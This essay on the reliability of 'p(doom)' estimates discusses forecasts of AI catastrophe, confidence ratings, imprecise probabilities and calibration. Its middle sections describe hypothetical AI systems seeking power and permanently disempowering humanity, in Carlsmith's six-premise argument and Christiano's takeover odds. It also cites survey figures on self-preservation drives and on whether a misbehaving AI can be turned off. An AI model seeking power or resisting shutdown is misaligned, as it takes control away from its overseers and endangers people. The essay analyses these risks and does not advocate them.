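Harford agreed with the second half and asked what a sensible estimate would even look like. People also make forecasts as small talk, to get attention or to build a reputation. Even when forecasters sincerely want to help, Harford doubts that accuracy is enough. A mainframe manufacturer once forecast world demand for computing power in millions of instructions per second. The forecast could have been accurate and still of little use, because the company hadn't asked whether the demand would be for mainframes or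 for laptops and game consoles. Likewise, a government couldn't learn from a correct p(doom) what to guard against. Harford is more hopeful about a project involving Tetlock in which AI forecasters estimate the chances of smaller AI disasters, starting at a thousand deaths or a billion pounds of damage. Those forecasts could be checked, since people would survive such disasters.

Other critics worry more about how the public will interpret the number. Gold (2026), in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, points out that when the head of alignment science at Anthropic says "10 per cent", most journalists and other non-technical people assume it is an expert estimate. Epidemiologists who gave figures during the Covid pandemic, by contrast, had earlier outbreaks, whole populations to study and well-tested biology. Gold doesn't mind technical people using credences to compare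 and update their beliefs, and thinks warnings about AI are reasonable, but wants the warnings made without numbers. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, calls p(doom) "a hunch with a percent sign" and says that accepting it means trusting a reputation where people would normally trust a method.

Cantrill (2026), in *The contagion of fear*, is angrier and focuses less on the number. As a first-year student, Cantrill and some friends told a packed computer lab, as a joke, that a virus was spreading through the machines. People panicked and lost their term papers, and some refused to believe the pranksters when they confessed. Cantrill thinks AI researchers are now abusing the public's trust in the same way, by making the most extraordinary claim a technologist can make without evidence to match. The percentage makes this worse, because parents of a newborn hear that AI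 has a more than one in ten chance of killing their child before middle school. But Cantrill would have made the same complaint about "AI could kill your child". Cantrill had objected to the use of numbers in a 2023 talk, *Intelligence is not enough*, which mocked a 5 per cent extinction estimate made "with zero methodology".

Cantrill does offer a reason to think the risk is low. Building things takes physical work as well as intelligence, robots can't yet do that work, and Cantrill sees no sign that they will in time for the feared extinction. This argument at least addresses the question, but it is also a forecast about the next ten years of robotics, with no more method behind it than Hubinger's forecast.

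Even critics of Hubinger's figure misreported it. Cantrill also attributes it to Jacob Coxon, who gave no probability, and Shendruk at one point changes "within the next decade" to "by 2030". Wright (2026), in *‘P(doom)’ Is Just Vibes Masquerading as Science*, adds that Hubinger had earlier put the chance of existential risk from AI at around 80 per cent. The two statements are compatible, since extinction within ten years is a narrower outcome, but anyone who took the headline number as Hubinger's overall view of the danger could have been badly misled. Benthall (2026), in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, traces part of the confusion to the lack of a defined hazard. Risk analysts multiply the probability of a defined hazard by what is exposed to it and how vulnerable that is, and "AI" is too vague to be a hazard in this sense.

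Paul Christiano's latest warning shows a drawback of following Gold's advice. In 2023 Christiano gave a 46 per cent chance (50 in round figures) that humanity would irreversibly spoil its future within ten years of building powerful AI. In September 2026 Christiano spoke of a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control in the very near term, as reported in Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026). That phrase avoids false precision, but readers can't tell from it whether Christiano has become more worried since 2023, or by how much.

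### Unreliable in both directions

In one of the best replies to Narayanan and Kapoor, a reader commenting on their essay asks how they can be confident that restricting AI development would increase the risk if nobody can estimate the risk. Narayanan and Kapoor also want policies that help even if the risk is negligible, and the reader asks whether those policies should also help if the risk is high.

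The reader is right that unreliability doesn't push an estimate towards zero. Someone who throws out every published p(doom) has no estimate left, which is different from having a low one. For example, the rule for AI companies described earlier paid for itself above a probability of 0.2 per cent. If the real figure could be anywhere from 0.001 to 10 per cent, a minister has no good reason to treat it as below 0.2 per cent. Hinton made a similar point in the BBC interview, saying that it would be silly to put the chance at only 1 per cent, according to a Chinese report, 凤凰网's *“AI教父”辛顿：AI灾难越来越近，10%概率灭掉人类不是危言耸听* (2026). This is hard to reconcile with the remark that nobody knows how to give a sensible estimate, because ruling out 1 per cent takes some knowledge too.

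Narayanan and Kapoor anticipated part of this. They mention that forecasters may also have reasons to underestimate the risk, but set those aside because the people asking for restrictions rely on high estimates. They would want the same scrutiny of low estimates if a future movement used those to justify restricting freedom. This position is consistent and doesn't depend on a low p(doom). But it puts the burden of proof on the side that wants restrictions, and societies don't always do that. A company with a new drug, for example, has to show that it is safe before selling it. Anyone who would treat advanced AI the same way can accept everything Narayanan and Kapoor write about forecasts and still favour restrictions.

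Their criticism is also narrower than people who quote them tend to suggest. They don't object to academics forecasting AI extinction, and think such forecasts may help companies. They say they largely agree with Alexander that people can give probabilities for one-off events, and that their complaint is empirical and concerns these particular forecasts in public policy. They would welcome forecasts of AI milestones as long as the outcome is clear. Even their most sweeping line, "cut the charade of quantification", comes in a passage about what policymakers do with the numbers. Their argument mostly doesn't apply to a commentator who offers a p(doom) as a personal opinion and explains it.

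These critics worry about policy arguments that multiply the probability of extinction by how bad it would be. If extinction is bad enough, even a tiny probability makes preventing it the most important thing in the world. They compare this to Pascal's wager, the argument that any chance of eternal happiness makes it rational to believe in God. Milder versions are common. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, Gowers (2026) explains why the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman is recruiting colleagues to work on AI safety. If mathematicians could lower the probability of extinction by 0.1 percentage points, the expected number of lives saved would be over eight million. The arithmetic is correct, but nobody has shown that mathematicians would achieve a reduction of 0.1 points, and with a reduction of 0.0001 points the expected number would be about eight thousand.

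Gowers's example depends only on a change in the probability, and another commenter on the essay argues that policy decisions always depend on the change. For asteroids, analysts can estimate the danger if people do nothing and then estimate how much a deflection programme would reduce it. The danger from AI exists only because people build the systems, and the companies building them also work on making them controllable because customers want products that follow instructions, so there is no obvious "do nothing" case to measure from. A p(doom) already includes the speaker's guess about how hard everyone will try to prevent the catastrophe, so a low figure can't show that the effort is unnecessary.

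Narayanan and Kapoor use a number themselves when they discuss Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, who called herself a techno-optimist because her p(doom) was only 15 per cent. They cite this as proof that people interpret the same figure very differently, and add that 15 per cent is about a thousand times the level they would be comfortable calling techno-optimist. That puts their limit near 0.015 per cent, or one in 7,000, well under the 0.38 per cent that the median superforecaster gave in the 2022 tournament.

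This doesn't strictly contradict their argument, because they are saying where the label "optimist" stops applying, not estimating the risk. But the remark works only if a reader can see that 15 per cent and 0.015 per cent are very different opinions, and that people holding either could reasonably be called optimists in conversation. Without the numbers, Khan and the two computer scientists could have agreed that they were all optimists and never noticed that they disagreed.

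## Middle positions: ranges, confidence ratings and shown working

Lina Khan's 15 per cent estimate made a disagreement visible, but nobody could tell from the figure whether she had studied the question for years or picked a number on the spot. Some defenders of numerical estimates accept that this is a gap. They would keep the number and ask the speaker to add, for instance, a rating of how solid it is or a published account of the steps that led to it.

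### How solid is the estimate?

US intelligence agencies already attach confidence ratings to their judgments, but it is hard to say what the ratings mean. In 2002 the agencies judged with "high confidence" that Iraq was continuing its weapons programmes. As Friedman and Zeckhauser (2017), in *Analytic Confidence and Political Decision Making*, point out, this could have meant a 90 per cent chance, or a 60 per cent chance that most analysts thought was about right. They propose splitting the rating into separate judgments:

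- **Reliability of the evidence** is how far an estimate depends on facts about the case and not on what the analyst assumed beforehand.
- **Range of reasonable opinion** is how widely sensible people could differ about the right estimate.
- **Responsiveness to new information** is how much the analyst expects further study to move the estimate, given the time and money available.

The quality of the evidence, the range of opinion and the effect of further study can vary independently. Climate scientists run detailed simulations, so their evidence is good, but different models still produce different results. Nobody has much solid evidence on whether the United States and China will go to war by 2030, and opinions vary widely, yet another month of study would hardly change anyone's estimate.

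Two presidents' decisions show why the distinctions matter. In 2007 Michael Hayden, the director of the CIA, told President Bush that a reactor in the Syrian desert was surely part of a weapons programme. But Hayden had found no other parts of the programme, so he had low confidence in that judgment. Bush decided against a strike. The reactor was years away from producing material for a weapon, so waiting carried little risk. President Obama had weaker evidence about Osama bin Laden's compound, and his analysts disagreed more. When officials first told him about the compound in autumn 2010, Obama asked them to find out more. By spring they had run out of ways to do so, and every week of delay gave bin Laden another chance to leave. Obama ordered the raid. Friedman and Zeckhauser argue that the only major change over those months was how much more anyone could expect to learn.

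They also tested whether officials use these distinctions without prompting. They gave 223 national security professionals three imaginary decisions, such as whether to raid a compound that had a 60 or 75 per cent chance of holding hostages, and varied what the analysts said about their own estimate. The officials were most willing to wait when the analysts said that further study could change the estimate, whether the analysts agreed (5.19 on a seven-point scale) or disagreed (5.32). When the analysts thought the estimate was settled, willingness to wait fell to 5.01 if they disagreed and 4.31 if they agreed. The differences were modest but sensible, and came from changing only a few lines of text.

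By these standards, a p(doom) does badly on evidence and on the range of opinion, which covers nearly the whole scale. Speakers could be more informative about responsiveness, but they rarely mention how much they expect new information to change their estimate. If someone whose estimate is 10 per cent expects a year of experiments to change it to 2 or 30 per cent, there is a strong case for paying for the experiments. There may also be a case for delaying costly rules until the results are in, unless waiting is dangerous, as it was in the bin Laden case.

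In standard decision theory, the reliability of the evidence behind a probability makes no direct difference, because a 10 per cent chance counts the same whether it comes from a thousand cases or a hunch. Friedman and Zeckhauser think reliability matters ethically, since many people object to a government causing harm without concrete justification. Narayanan and Kapoor make a similar complaint about AI policy, but here it is a reason to label the number with the reliability of its evidence rather than to drop it.

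### The IPCC's two scales

The IPCC, whose probability phrases readers misinterpreted in Budescu's experiments, uses separate scales for likelihood and confidence. The likelihood scale runs from "exceptionally unlikely" (0 to 1 per cent) to "virtually certain" (99 to 100 per cent). The confidence scale runs from "very low" to "very high" and has no percentages. Under the *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010), authors grade the evidence as limited, medium or robust and the agreement as low, medium or high. They use both grades to choose a confidence level and must explain their reasoning in the text.

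Authors should normally state the likelihood of an event only when their confidence is high or very high. If a process is poorly known or impossible to measure, they should leave out both the likelihood and the confidence level, and instead report the two grades and explain what the outcome depends on.

An assessment of human extinction from AI written under these rules would probably contain no p(doom), only "limited evidence, low agreement" and a discussion of the causes. It couldn't use 50 per cent, as Scott Alexander recommends for someone who knows nothing, because the guidance rules out "about as likely as not" as a way to express ignorance. But a minister reading those two grades couldn't tell whether the authors thought the chance was one in ten or one in a million. Mastrandrea and colleagues seem to have recognised this problem, since they also ask authors to report on unlikely outcomes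 with severe consequences, in numbers where possible.

*Confident, likely, or both?*, a study of three later IPCC special reports, cites criticism that authors applied the IPCC's framework inconsistently and that the distinctions between its scales remain unclear. A lone commentator on AI, with no author team or review editors, would probably have more trouble using it.

### Belief as a range

A commentator who thinks the evidence can't support a single figure might say "1 to 20 per cent". Usually the commentator has a best guess somewhere in the middle. Some philosophers use a range to make the stronger claim that the person's belief is the whole set of numbers, and that no number in the set is the real one. They call this an imprecise probability.

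In *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, Elga (2010) rejects the idea that some evidence supports only a range of probabilities, but gives a good example of its appeal. A stranger on the street pulls a tube of toothpaste out of a bag, then a live jellyfish, then a travel-sized tube of toothpaste. How likely is the next object to be toothpaste? An answer of 54 per cent seems no better than 18 per cent, and a cleverer person with the same evidence would be no better placed to choose.

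Elga objects that imprecise beliefs permit foolish choices. He uses a pair of bets designed for a belief of 10 to 80 per cent, and the stakes below are adapted to a belief of 1 to 20 per cent. The bets are on an AI accident that kills at least a million people by 2040, because someone must survive to collect. A bookmaker offers bet A and, immediately afterwards, bet B. The bettor knows both are coming, learns nothing in between and cares only about the money.

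| | Accident happens | No accident | Expected value at 1% | Expected value at 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bet A | lose $88 | win $12 | +$11 | −$8 |
| Bet B | win $92 | lose $8 | −$7 | +$12 |
| Both bets | win $4 | win $4 | +$4 | +$4 |

Anyone with a single probability will take at least one bet, because A is worth taking below 12 per cent and B is worth taking above 8. For someone whose belief is the whole range, each bet looks good at one end and bad at the other. If such a person may accept or refuse either one, they may refuse both and pass up a certain $4, which Elga thinks no perfectly rational person would do. A defender of ranges could tell the bettor to use the midpoint, 10.5 per cent. Elga replies that if the evidence is too vague to fix an exact probability, it is strange for it to fix exact betting odds.

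There is a way out, which Elga (2012), in *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp*, accepts and credits to other philosophers. The bettor judges each option by its lowest expected value anywhere in the range, and thinks ahead:

- After accepting A, the bettor would accept B too, because both together guarantee $4 while A alone could be worth −$8.
- After refusing A, the bettor would also refuse B, which could be worth −$7, and end up with nothing.

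So the bettor accepts A, then B, and collects the $4. As a strange side effect, the rule sometimes requires people to pay to avoid learning something relevant. But it shows that someone can have an imprecise belief and still handle this pair of bets sensibly.

Even if Elga is right, his argument doesn't justify a p(doom) given to two decimal places. He argues that a perfectly rational person has some exact probability, but he leaves open whether the evidence supports the same one for everyone.

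A range is enough for many decisions. In the earlier example of a rule for AI companies, the threshold was 0.2 per cent, so a minister whose estimate is "1 to 20 per cent" does not need to narrow it. If the threshold fell inside the range, the minister would have to narrow it or settle on a single figure. Friedman and Zeckhauser argue in *Handling and Mishandling Estimative Probability* that people can always condense a range into a single, clearer estimate.

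### Carlsmith's six premises

A speaker can also show how they reached a number. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) splits one route to catastrophe by 2070 into six premises and gives a credence for each, assuming the earlier ones are true. Their product is 0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95, or about 5.1 per cent. The last two columns of the table show the product if one credence changes by ten percentage points and the others stay the same.

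| Premise | Credence | Total if 10 points lower | Total if 10 points higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| People can afford to build highly capable AI systems that make plans and understand power | 65% | 4.3% | 5.9% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 4.5% | 5.8% |
| Systems that won't seek power are much harder to build than ones that will but still look attractive to use | 40% | 3.9% | 6.4% |
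| Some systems seek power and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 4.3% | 5.9% |
| They permanently disempower almost all of humanity | 40% | 3.9% | 6.4% |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 4.6% | 5.4% (at 100%) |

Changing one credence by ten points makes little difference, but changes in the same direction compound. Raising every credence by ten points (with the last capped at 100 per cent) gives an overall probability of 12.7 per cent, and lowering every credence by ten points gives 1.6 per cent. Two people who differ by at most 20 points on each premise could therefore reach overall probabilities that differ by a factor of about eight.

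In May 2022 Carlsmith raised the total to above 10 per cent. The note announcing this gives no new credences for the premises, so readers can't see which ones changed. He probably raised several, because doubling the total by changing only one would have meant raising a premise from 40 per cent to nearly 80.

The main advantage of this format is that readers can replace the parts they reject. Someone who is now sure that the systems in the first premise will arrive by 2070 can enter 100 per cent there and get a total of 7.9 per cent. Carlsmith asks readers to hold the numbers "very lightly". He cautions that detailed visions of the future usually turn out wrong, and that most of the people he discusses AI risk with already worry about it.

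### Too many stages

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI, thinks such calculations commit what he calls the multiple-stage fallacy. Anyone can make a claim look improbable by dividing it into enough stages, because people hesitate to call any stage nearly certain and the product shrinks with each one. Someone who is unsure about every stage and gives each 50 per cent will reach 12.5 per cent with three stages and about 1.6 per cent with six. His colleague Nate Soares makes this criticism of the report in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*.

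Multiplying the probabilities of successive stages is correct if each figure assumes that the earlier stages have happened, but people find it hard to imagine that they have. Suppose it is equally likely that AI is hard to control, in which case each of three bad stages has a 90 per cent chance, or easy to control, in which case each has a 10 per cent chance. Before anything happens, every stage has a 50 per cent chance, and a careless forecaster multiplies these to get 12.5 per cent. The true probability of all three is 36.5 per cent, because the first bad stage is evidence that control is hard. It raises the chance of the second to 82 per cent, and the first two raise the chance of the third to 89 per cent. Soares similarly argues that if the future follows the first stages of a prediction, whoever made it probably understood something, and the later stages deserve more trust.

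Carlsmith had anticipated the charge, and in an appendix to the report he restates the argument with three premises and still gets a total of about 5 per cent. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because he deliberately kept his figures consistent across versions. His better reply is that a short argument can leave unstated the conditions that a long one spells out, and that some outcomes do require many things to happen. He also concedes that his total is a lower bound, since power-seeking AI could cause a catastrophe even if some of the premises are false.

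Soares's own figures suggest that he and Carlsmith disagree mainly about AI, not about the number of stages. For Carlsmith's three-premise version, Soares gives 85, 95 and 95 per cent, which multiply to about 77 per cent. That is 72 percentage points above Carlsmith's figure for the same three stages.

Soares recommends breaking down the hopeful outcome as well, and sketches an argument in which humanity survives to 2070 only if three conditions all hold. If each has a 50 per cent chance, the probability of survival is 12.5 per cent and that of doom is 87.5 per cent. Carlsmith replies that survival doesn't strictly need all three, since even a research community that isn't very competent might solve an easy version of the problem. The reply is fair, and critics make the same kind of objection to long arguments for doom. If a forecaster calculates the two probabilities separately and they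 don't add up to 100 per cent, at least one of them is wrong, but the mismatch doesn't show which.

### Where the digits come from

Showing the working doesn't make the result precise. A June 2025 post on the Effective Altruism Forum uses the same 11 claims as the essay that arrived at 17.42 per cent, but gets a baseline of 30.63 per cent. The writer then multiplies this by 0.75 because past predictions of doom have failed, by 0.2 because superforecasters think an AI catastrophe is unlikely, and by 0.6 because AI developers and top officials seem to think so too, which gives 2.76 per cent.

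The three digits in the estimate come from multiplying the factors together. The writer says one input, an 80 per cent chance that things go well once people can align a superintelligence, rests on "nothing but vibes". Changing the superforecaster factor from 0.2 to 0.3 would raise the result to 4.1 per cent. The factors also overlap, because superforecasters presumably know that past predictions of doom failed.

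The writer also calls the three multipliers Bayes factors but applies them to the probability of the event, when a Bayes factor multiplies its odds. A baseline of 30.63 per cent means odds of about 0.44 to 1. The factors multiply to 0.09, which brings the odds down to about 0.04 to 1, or 3.8 per cent. One commenter suggested that the post's factors could never have produced an answer above 9 per cent, but that ceiling is a result of the same mistake. With the correct method, a baseline of 99 per cent would have given about 90 per cent. Readers can find the mistake only because the writer published every step, which most people who give a p(doom) have not done.

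Paul Christiano's April 2023 breakdown is less elaborate but in some ways more informative, because it gives a separate figure for each outcome. Christiano put the chance of an AI takeover at 22 per cent. He put the chance that most humans die within ten years of building powerful AI at 20 per cent, with 11 points from a takeover and 9 from other causes, such as a more destructive war. He also gave a 46 per cent chance that humanity irreversibly spoils its future, which is the sum of the 22 points for takeover, the 9 for deaths without one and 15 for other failures, such as a permanent dystopia.

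Someone who heard only "46 per cent" could easily take it as the chance that everyone dies, but Christiano put the chance of even most people dying at less than half that. The breakdown also shows that he expected most humans to survive in about half of all takeovers, which a single p(doom) could not convey. He wrote that his answer might be 50 per cent one day and 33 or 66 the next, and told readers to treat the numbers as having half a significant figure.

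## The case that near-certainty should lower trust

Christiano could admit that his answer drifted between 33 and 66 per cent because it sat near the middle of the scale. Someone who says 99.9 per cent has no room for that kind of drift, because moving to 95 per cent the next day would raise their estimated chance of avoiding catastrophe fifty-fold, from 0.1 to 5 per cent.

In an April 2025 interview, Geoffrey Hinton put the probability that AI takes control at "very likely more than 1% and very likely less than 99%" (Nolan, 2025, *‘Godfather of AI’ says AI is like a cute tiger cub*). Roman Yampolskiy and Yann LeCun have both given figures outside those limits, although Hinton said that pretty much all the experts can agree on them. Hinton offered no argument for the limits, but there is a good one in a paper about particle accelerators.

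### The chance that the argument is wrong

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, imagine a scientific report that puts the chance of some catastrophe at one in a billion. Strictly, that is the chance of catastrophe if the report's argument is sound. A reader wants the chance overall, which is

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

Here X means that the catastrophe happens, A means that the argument is sound, and P(X | A) is the probability of X if A is true. The overall probability of X is an average of its probability if the argument is sound and its probability if the argument is flawed, weighted by how likely each case is. If the argument has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, and the catastrophe would then have a one in a thousand chance of happening, the total is just over one in a million. That is a thousand times the report's figure,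 and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the argument is flawed.

One in a thousand is probably too small an allowance for error. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between one in a thousand and one in a hundred biomedical papers if every journal faced the same scrutiny as the leading ones. Physicists make serious mistakes too. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, because they had overlooked the effect of one ingredient, lithium-7.

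Physicists also missed a flaw in the safety case for the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider at Brookhaven, New York. One influential analysis put the risk of a particular disaster below two in a billion per year. Its argument had about 30 steps, so even a one in ten thousand chance of error at each step would make the chance of a flaw somewhere about 0.3 per cent. The collider had run for five years when Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed the flaw. Physicists had reasoned that the collider was safe because similar collisions happen in nature and the Earth has survived. But nobody would be around to observe a planet that had not survived, so the Earth's survival was weaker evidence than they had assumed. Tegmark and Bostrom repaired the argument and still found a tiny risk. Because a flawed argument can have a true conclusion, the formula needs a separate figure for the risk if the argument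 fails.

### Both ends of the scale

Ord and colleagues were concerned with very low estimates, but they note that the reasoning is symmetric. Suppose a commentator has an argument that yields a 99.9 per cent chance of AI catastrophe. The argument is 90 per cent likely to be sound, and if it is flawed the odds are even:

0.90 × 0.999 + 0.10 × 0.50 = 0.949, or about 95 per cent

An optimist's argument yields 0.01 per cent. It is 95 per cent likely to be sound, and if it is flawed the chance of catastrophe is 5 per cent:

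0.95 × 0.0001 + 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0026, or about 0.26 per cent

These inputs are illustrative, and nobody has measured them. The pessimist's corrected figure is still alarming, and few decisions would depend on the difference between 99.9 and 95 per cent. The optimist's corrected figure is still small, but it is 26 times the original and exceeds 0.2 per cent, the threshold above which the benefits of the rule for AI companies in the earlier example outweighed its costs. A minister who believed the original "0.01 per cent" would reject the rule, but would adopt it after allowing for error. The allowance hardly matters in the middle of the scale. With the optimist's other inputs, an argument that yields 10 per cent supports a figure of 9.75 per cent.

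The formula can also be used in reverse to find the largest chance of a flaw in the argument that is consistent with a stated probability. The table assumes that the argument, if sound, would settle the question completely.

| Stated probability | Chance of catastrophe if the argument is flawed | Largest chance of a flaw |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 50% | 1 in 50 |
| 99.999999%, the highest figure reported for Yampolskiy | 50% | 1 in 50 million |
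| 0.01%, LeCun's upper limit | 5% | 1 in 500 |

One in 50 is demanding but conceivable. One in 50 million is not credible for any argument about the future of a technology.

The totals depend heavily on the middle column. An optimist could say that new technologies don't kill everyone, so the chance of catastrophe is one in a million even if the optimist's argument is flawed. The optimist's total then stays at about 0.01 per cent, while the pessimist's total, with the same assumption, falls to 90 per cent. So the correction is symmetric only for someone who doesn't already favour one side. But the middle column is the chance of catastrophe if the optimist's reasons for dismissing it are wrong, and one in a million is hard to defend there. Ord and colleagues raised the same difficulty about the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator at CERN. They thought few people would dispute that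 "we really have very little idea" what value to use.

A second, independent argument can justify much more confidence. If two arguments for doom each have a 10 per cent chance of a flaw, there is only a 1 per cent chance that both fail, and the pessimist's 95 per cent becomes 99.4. The LHC's physicists similarly argued that any black holes the machine made would evaporate, and also that if such black holes were stable and dangerous, they would have destroyed white dwarfs and neutron stars that astronomers can still see. Arguments about AI are rarely so independent, because many share a premise, such as an assumption about whether people could correct a very capable system after something went wrong.

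### Confidence inside and outside an argument

*Confidence levels inside and outside an argument* (Alexander, 2010) distinguishes the internal confidence level, which is the probability that an argument or model assigns, from the external level, which is how strongly a person should believe the conclusion after allowing for mistakes. Alexander imagines an election model that gives the incumbent a 999,999,999 in a billion chance of winning. Programmers leave in ruinous bugs, and website staff swap two candidates' figures, more often than once in a billion times, so a reader should be much less confident of the result than the model's figure implies.

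Alexander argues that any doubt about the model is a reason to move part of the way back to 50 per cent, even if a bug could just as easily have made the figure too low. The reader started at 50 per cent, he says, and had only the model as a reason to move.

Days before the 2016 US presidential election, the Princeton Election Consortium's *All estimates point toward HRC>50% probability. What determines the exact number?* defended a 98 to 99 per cent chance that Hillary Clinton would win. The post conceded that a more conservative assumption gave about 95 per cent, and that probabilities above 90 per cent are difficult to estimate. A rival site, FiveThirtyEight, gave Clinton a 60 to 70 per cent chance. She lost. One election isn't enough to tell which model was better, but the forecaster had already expressed doubts about the assumptions behind the 98 to 99 per cent figure.

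Scientists can also quote an internal probability as though it were an external one. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), the physicist Michelangelo Mangano cited probabilities of disaster below 10⁻⁴⁰ at an Oxford conference. Mangano's earlier safety analysis with Steven Giddings gave no probability. A figure of 10⁻⁴⁰ may be correct within a theory, but the chance that physicists have misunderstood something relevant is far larger. *Fundamental Physics, Existential Risks and Human Futures* (2026) observes that scientists have always tended to be overconfident in the theories of their day.

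Nobody can calculate an external level from the model itself because, as *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* points out, no model can estimate the chance that it is wrong, or what the risk would be if it were. Narayanan and Kapoor make this point against forecasts of AI extinction in general, but it weakens near-certain forecasts most. In the optimist's calculation above, 0.25 of the 0.26 per cent comes from the guess about error.

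*In defence of epistemic modesty*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, distinguishes a credence "by my lights" from a credence "all things considered", which also takes account of what well-informed people think. A listener who hears "99 per cent" usually can't tell which one the speaker means, and the post notes that few people outside the effective altruism and rationalist communities try to separate them. It recommends publishing the personal credence in most cases, so that readers who combine several people's views don't count the same opinion twice. Hinton gave both figures in June 2024. A commentator who says "99 per cent by my lights, 80 all things considered" has an extreme personal view but isn't claiming to be infallible.

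### How often a near-certain speaker must be right

Under the logarithmic score, saying 99 per cent scores better on average than saying 90 only for someone who is right more than about 96 per cent of the time. If the event happens, saying 99 instead of 90 improves the score by ln(0.99/0.90), or 0.095. If it doesn't, saying 99 worsens the score by ln(0.10/0.01), or 2.303, so the speaker has to be right about 24 times for each mistake to break even.

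Moving from 99 to 99.9 per cent is harder to justify. It adds the same 2.303 to the penalty for being wrong but gains only 0.009 when the speaker is right, so they need to be right about 254 times for each mistake. The same ratios apply to moving from 10 to 1 per cent or from 1 to 0.1.

The pessimist in the worked example had an argument that yielded 99.9 per cent and was very probably sound. Even so, the corrected figure of 95 per cent is just below the break-even point. If limited to 90 or 99 per cent, the pessimist would get a better expected score by saying 90.

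Nobody has a record of 25 comparable forecasts about AI catastrophe, let alone 255, so listeners have to take a near-certain speaker's reliability on trust. Data on how often confident forecasts on other subjects turn out to be wrong can help listeners judge how much trust is reasonable.

### Where near-certainty is ordinary

People are nearly certain about thousands of things every day, and they are usually right. *Strong Evidence is Common* gives the example of Mark Xu telling someone his name. The listener would probably bet at 20 to 1 that "Mark Xu" is on his driving licence. Before he spoke, the odds against that name were at least a million to one, so hearing it shifted the odds by a factor of about 20 million. If the listener distrusted all near-certainty, they would have to check the licence before believing him.

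*Weak evidence is common*, a parody written in reply, describes asking someone whether they are evil. The answer "no" is almost no evidence, because evil people would say it too, whereas a name is strong evidence, because hardly anyone gives a false one in ordinary conversation. In *Three Things I've Learned About Bayes' Rule*, Xu suggests that someone confused enough to calculate probabilities explicitly probably doesn't have very strong evidence. Most people who argue about AI catastrophe are in that position.

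Very low probabilities can be reasonable too. Alexander gives any one player in a billion-player lottery a one in a billion chance of winning, and doesn't raise it in case he has misunderstood the lottery, since a rigged draw is no more likely to favour that player than any other. Ord and colleagues consider the worry that their method would forbid dropping a pencil, because nobody can prove that doing so won't destroy the world. They answer that no plausible mechanism connects the two, and that *not* dropping the pencil seems just as likely to destroy the world.

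Some commenters on Alexander's post thought readers would misuse it. One complained that people on the forum called a tiny probability of God's existence too low only because of a general worry about overconfidence. Another jokingly demanded an assessment of whether cryptography might end the world. They have a point, because doubt about someone's reasoning doesn't create a danger where there was no reason to suspect one.

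Near-certainty should therefore count against a speaker only when well-informed people dispute the answer and nobody has been able to test this kind of reasoning against outcomes. That excludes claims about names, capital cities and lotteries, but includes claims about AI catastrophe. In Field's survey, 51 per cent of the experts agreed that drives for self-preservation and control would emerge in sufficiently advanced AI, and 35 per cent agreed that people can always turn off an AI that behaves badly. When two people have seen much the same evidence and one says 99 per cent while the other says zero, at least one of them has been convinced by a bad argument, and neither can reasonably put the chance of being that person as low as one in 50 million.

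Each camp can find reasons to discount the other. Field found that the least worried experts knew least about ideas from AI safety, while the most worried were slightly less familiar with practical machine learning. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that superintelligence would kill everybody. In *But experts don’t all agree about the risks!*, they respond that a lack of consensus is a sign of an immature field, and that readers should study the arguments themselves. This is sensible advice, but an argument that looks sound is more likely to be wrong in an immature field.

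A speaker can also sound nearly certain because the outcome is narrowly defined. *Against If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies*, a critical review, rejects the book's near-certainty. The reviewer gives a 2.6 per cent chance that misaligned AI (AI with goals its makers didn't intend) will kill or disempower everyone, and so is 97.4 per cent sure that it won't. That confidence is also beyond the break-even, but in the opposite direction from the book's. However, the reviewer adds about 8 per cent for extinction or permanent disempowerment through other uses of AI, for a total of roughly 10 per cent.

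### Discounting the claim and discounting the speaker

A listener who hears "99.9 per cent" and settles on 95 has discounted the claim, but the formula gives no reason to discount the speaker, which would mean expecting that person's other statements to be less reliable too.

In *The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content* (Collins, Hahn and colleagues, 2018), participants read claims attributed to either a clinical nurse specialist or a drug addict, such as that valium is one of the best remedies for a severe cough. They thought less of a source who said something unexpected, and they gave less weight to claims from sources they thought unreliable.

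One of the models that Collins and colleagues discuss shows how the two judgements can come apart. In this model, a reliable source always reports the truth and an unreliable one in effect tosses a coin. Suppose a listener gives AI doom a 5 per cent chance, and thinks a commentator is 70 per cent likely to be reliable. The commentator announces that doom is coming. The listener's trust becomes

(0.70 × 0.05) / (0.70 × 0.05 + 0.30 × 0.50) = 0.19

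So the announcement lowers the listener's trust in the commentator from 70 to 19 per cent, but raises the listener's probability of doom from 5 to 23 per cent.

A listener who already gave doom a 90 per cent chance would instead raise their trust in the commentator from 70 to 81 per cent. In this model, people trust whoever agrees with them, and each camp could grow more confident without learning anything about AI. Von Sydow, Merdes and Hahn call some recent results for a related model "disastrous" in *The Temporal Dynamics of Belief-based Updating of Epistemic Trust*.

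Listeners can object to near-certainty whatever their own p(doom), because the objection is that the speaker has left almost no room for error on a question where error is common. This is evidence of poor calibration, so it is a reason to be wary of the speaker's other probabilities. It is a much weaker reason to doubt their account of how an AI system works or what happened in an experiment.

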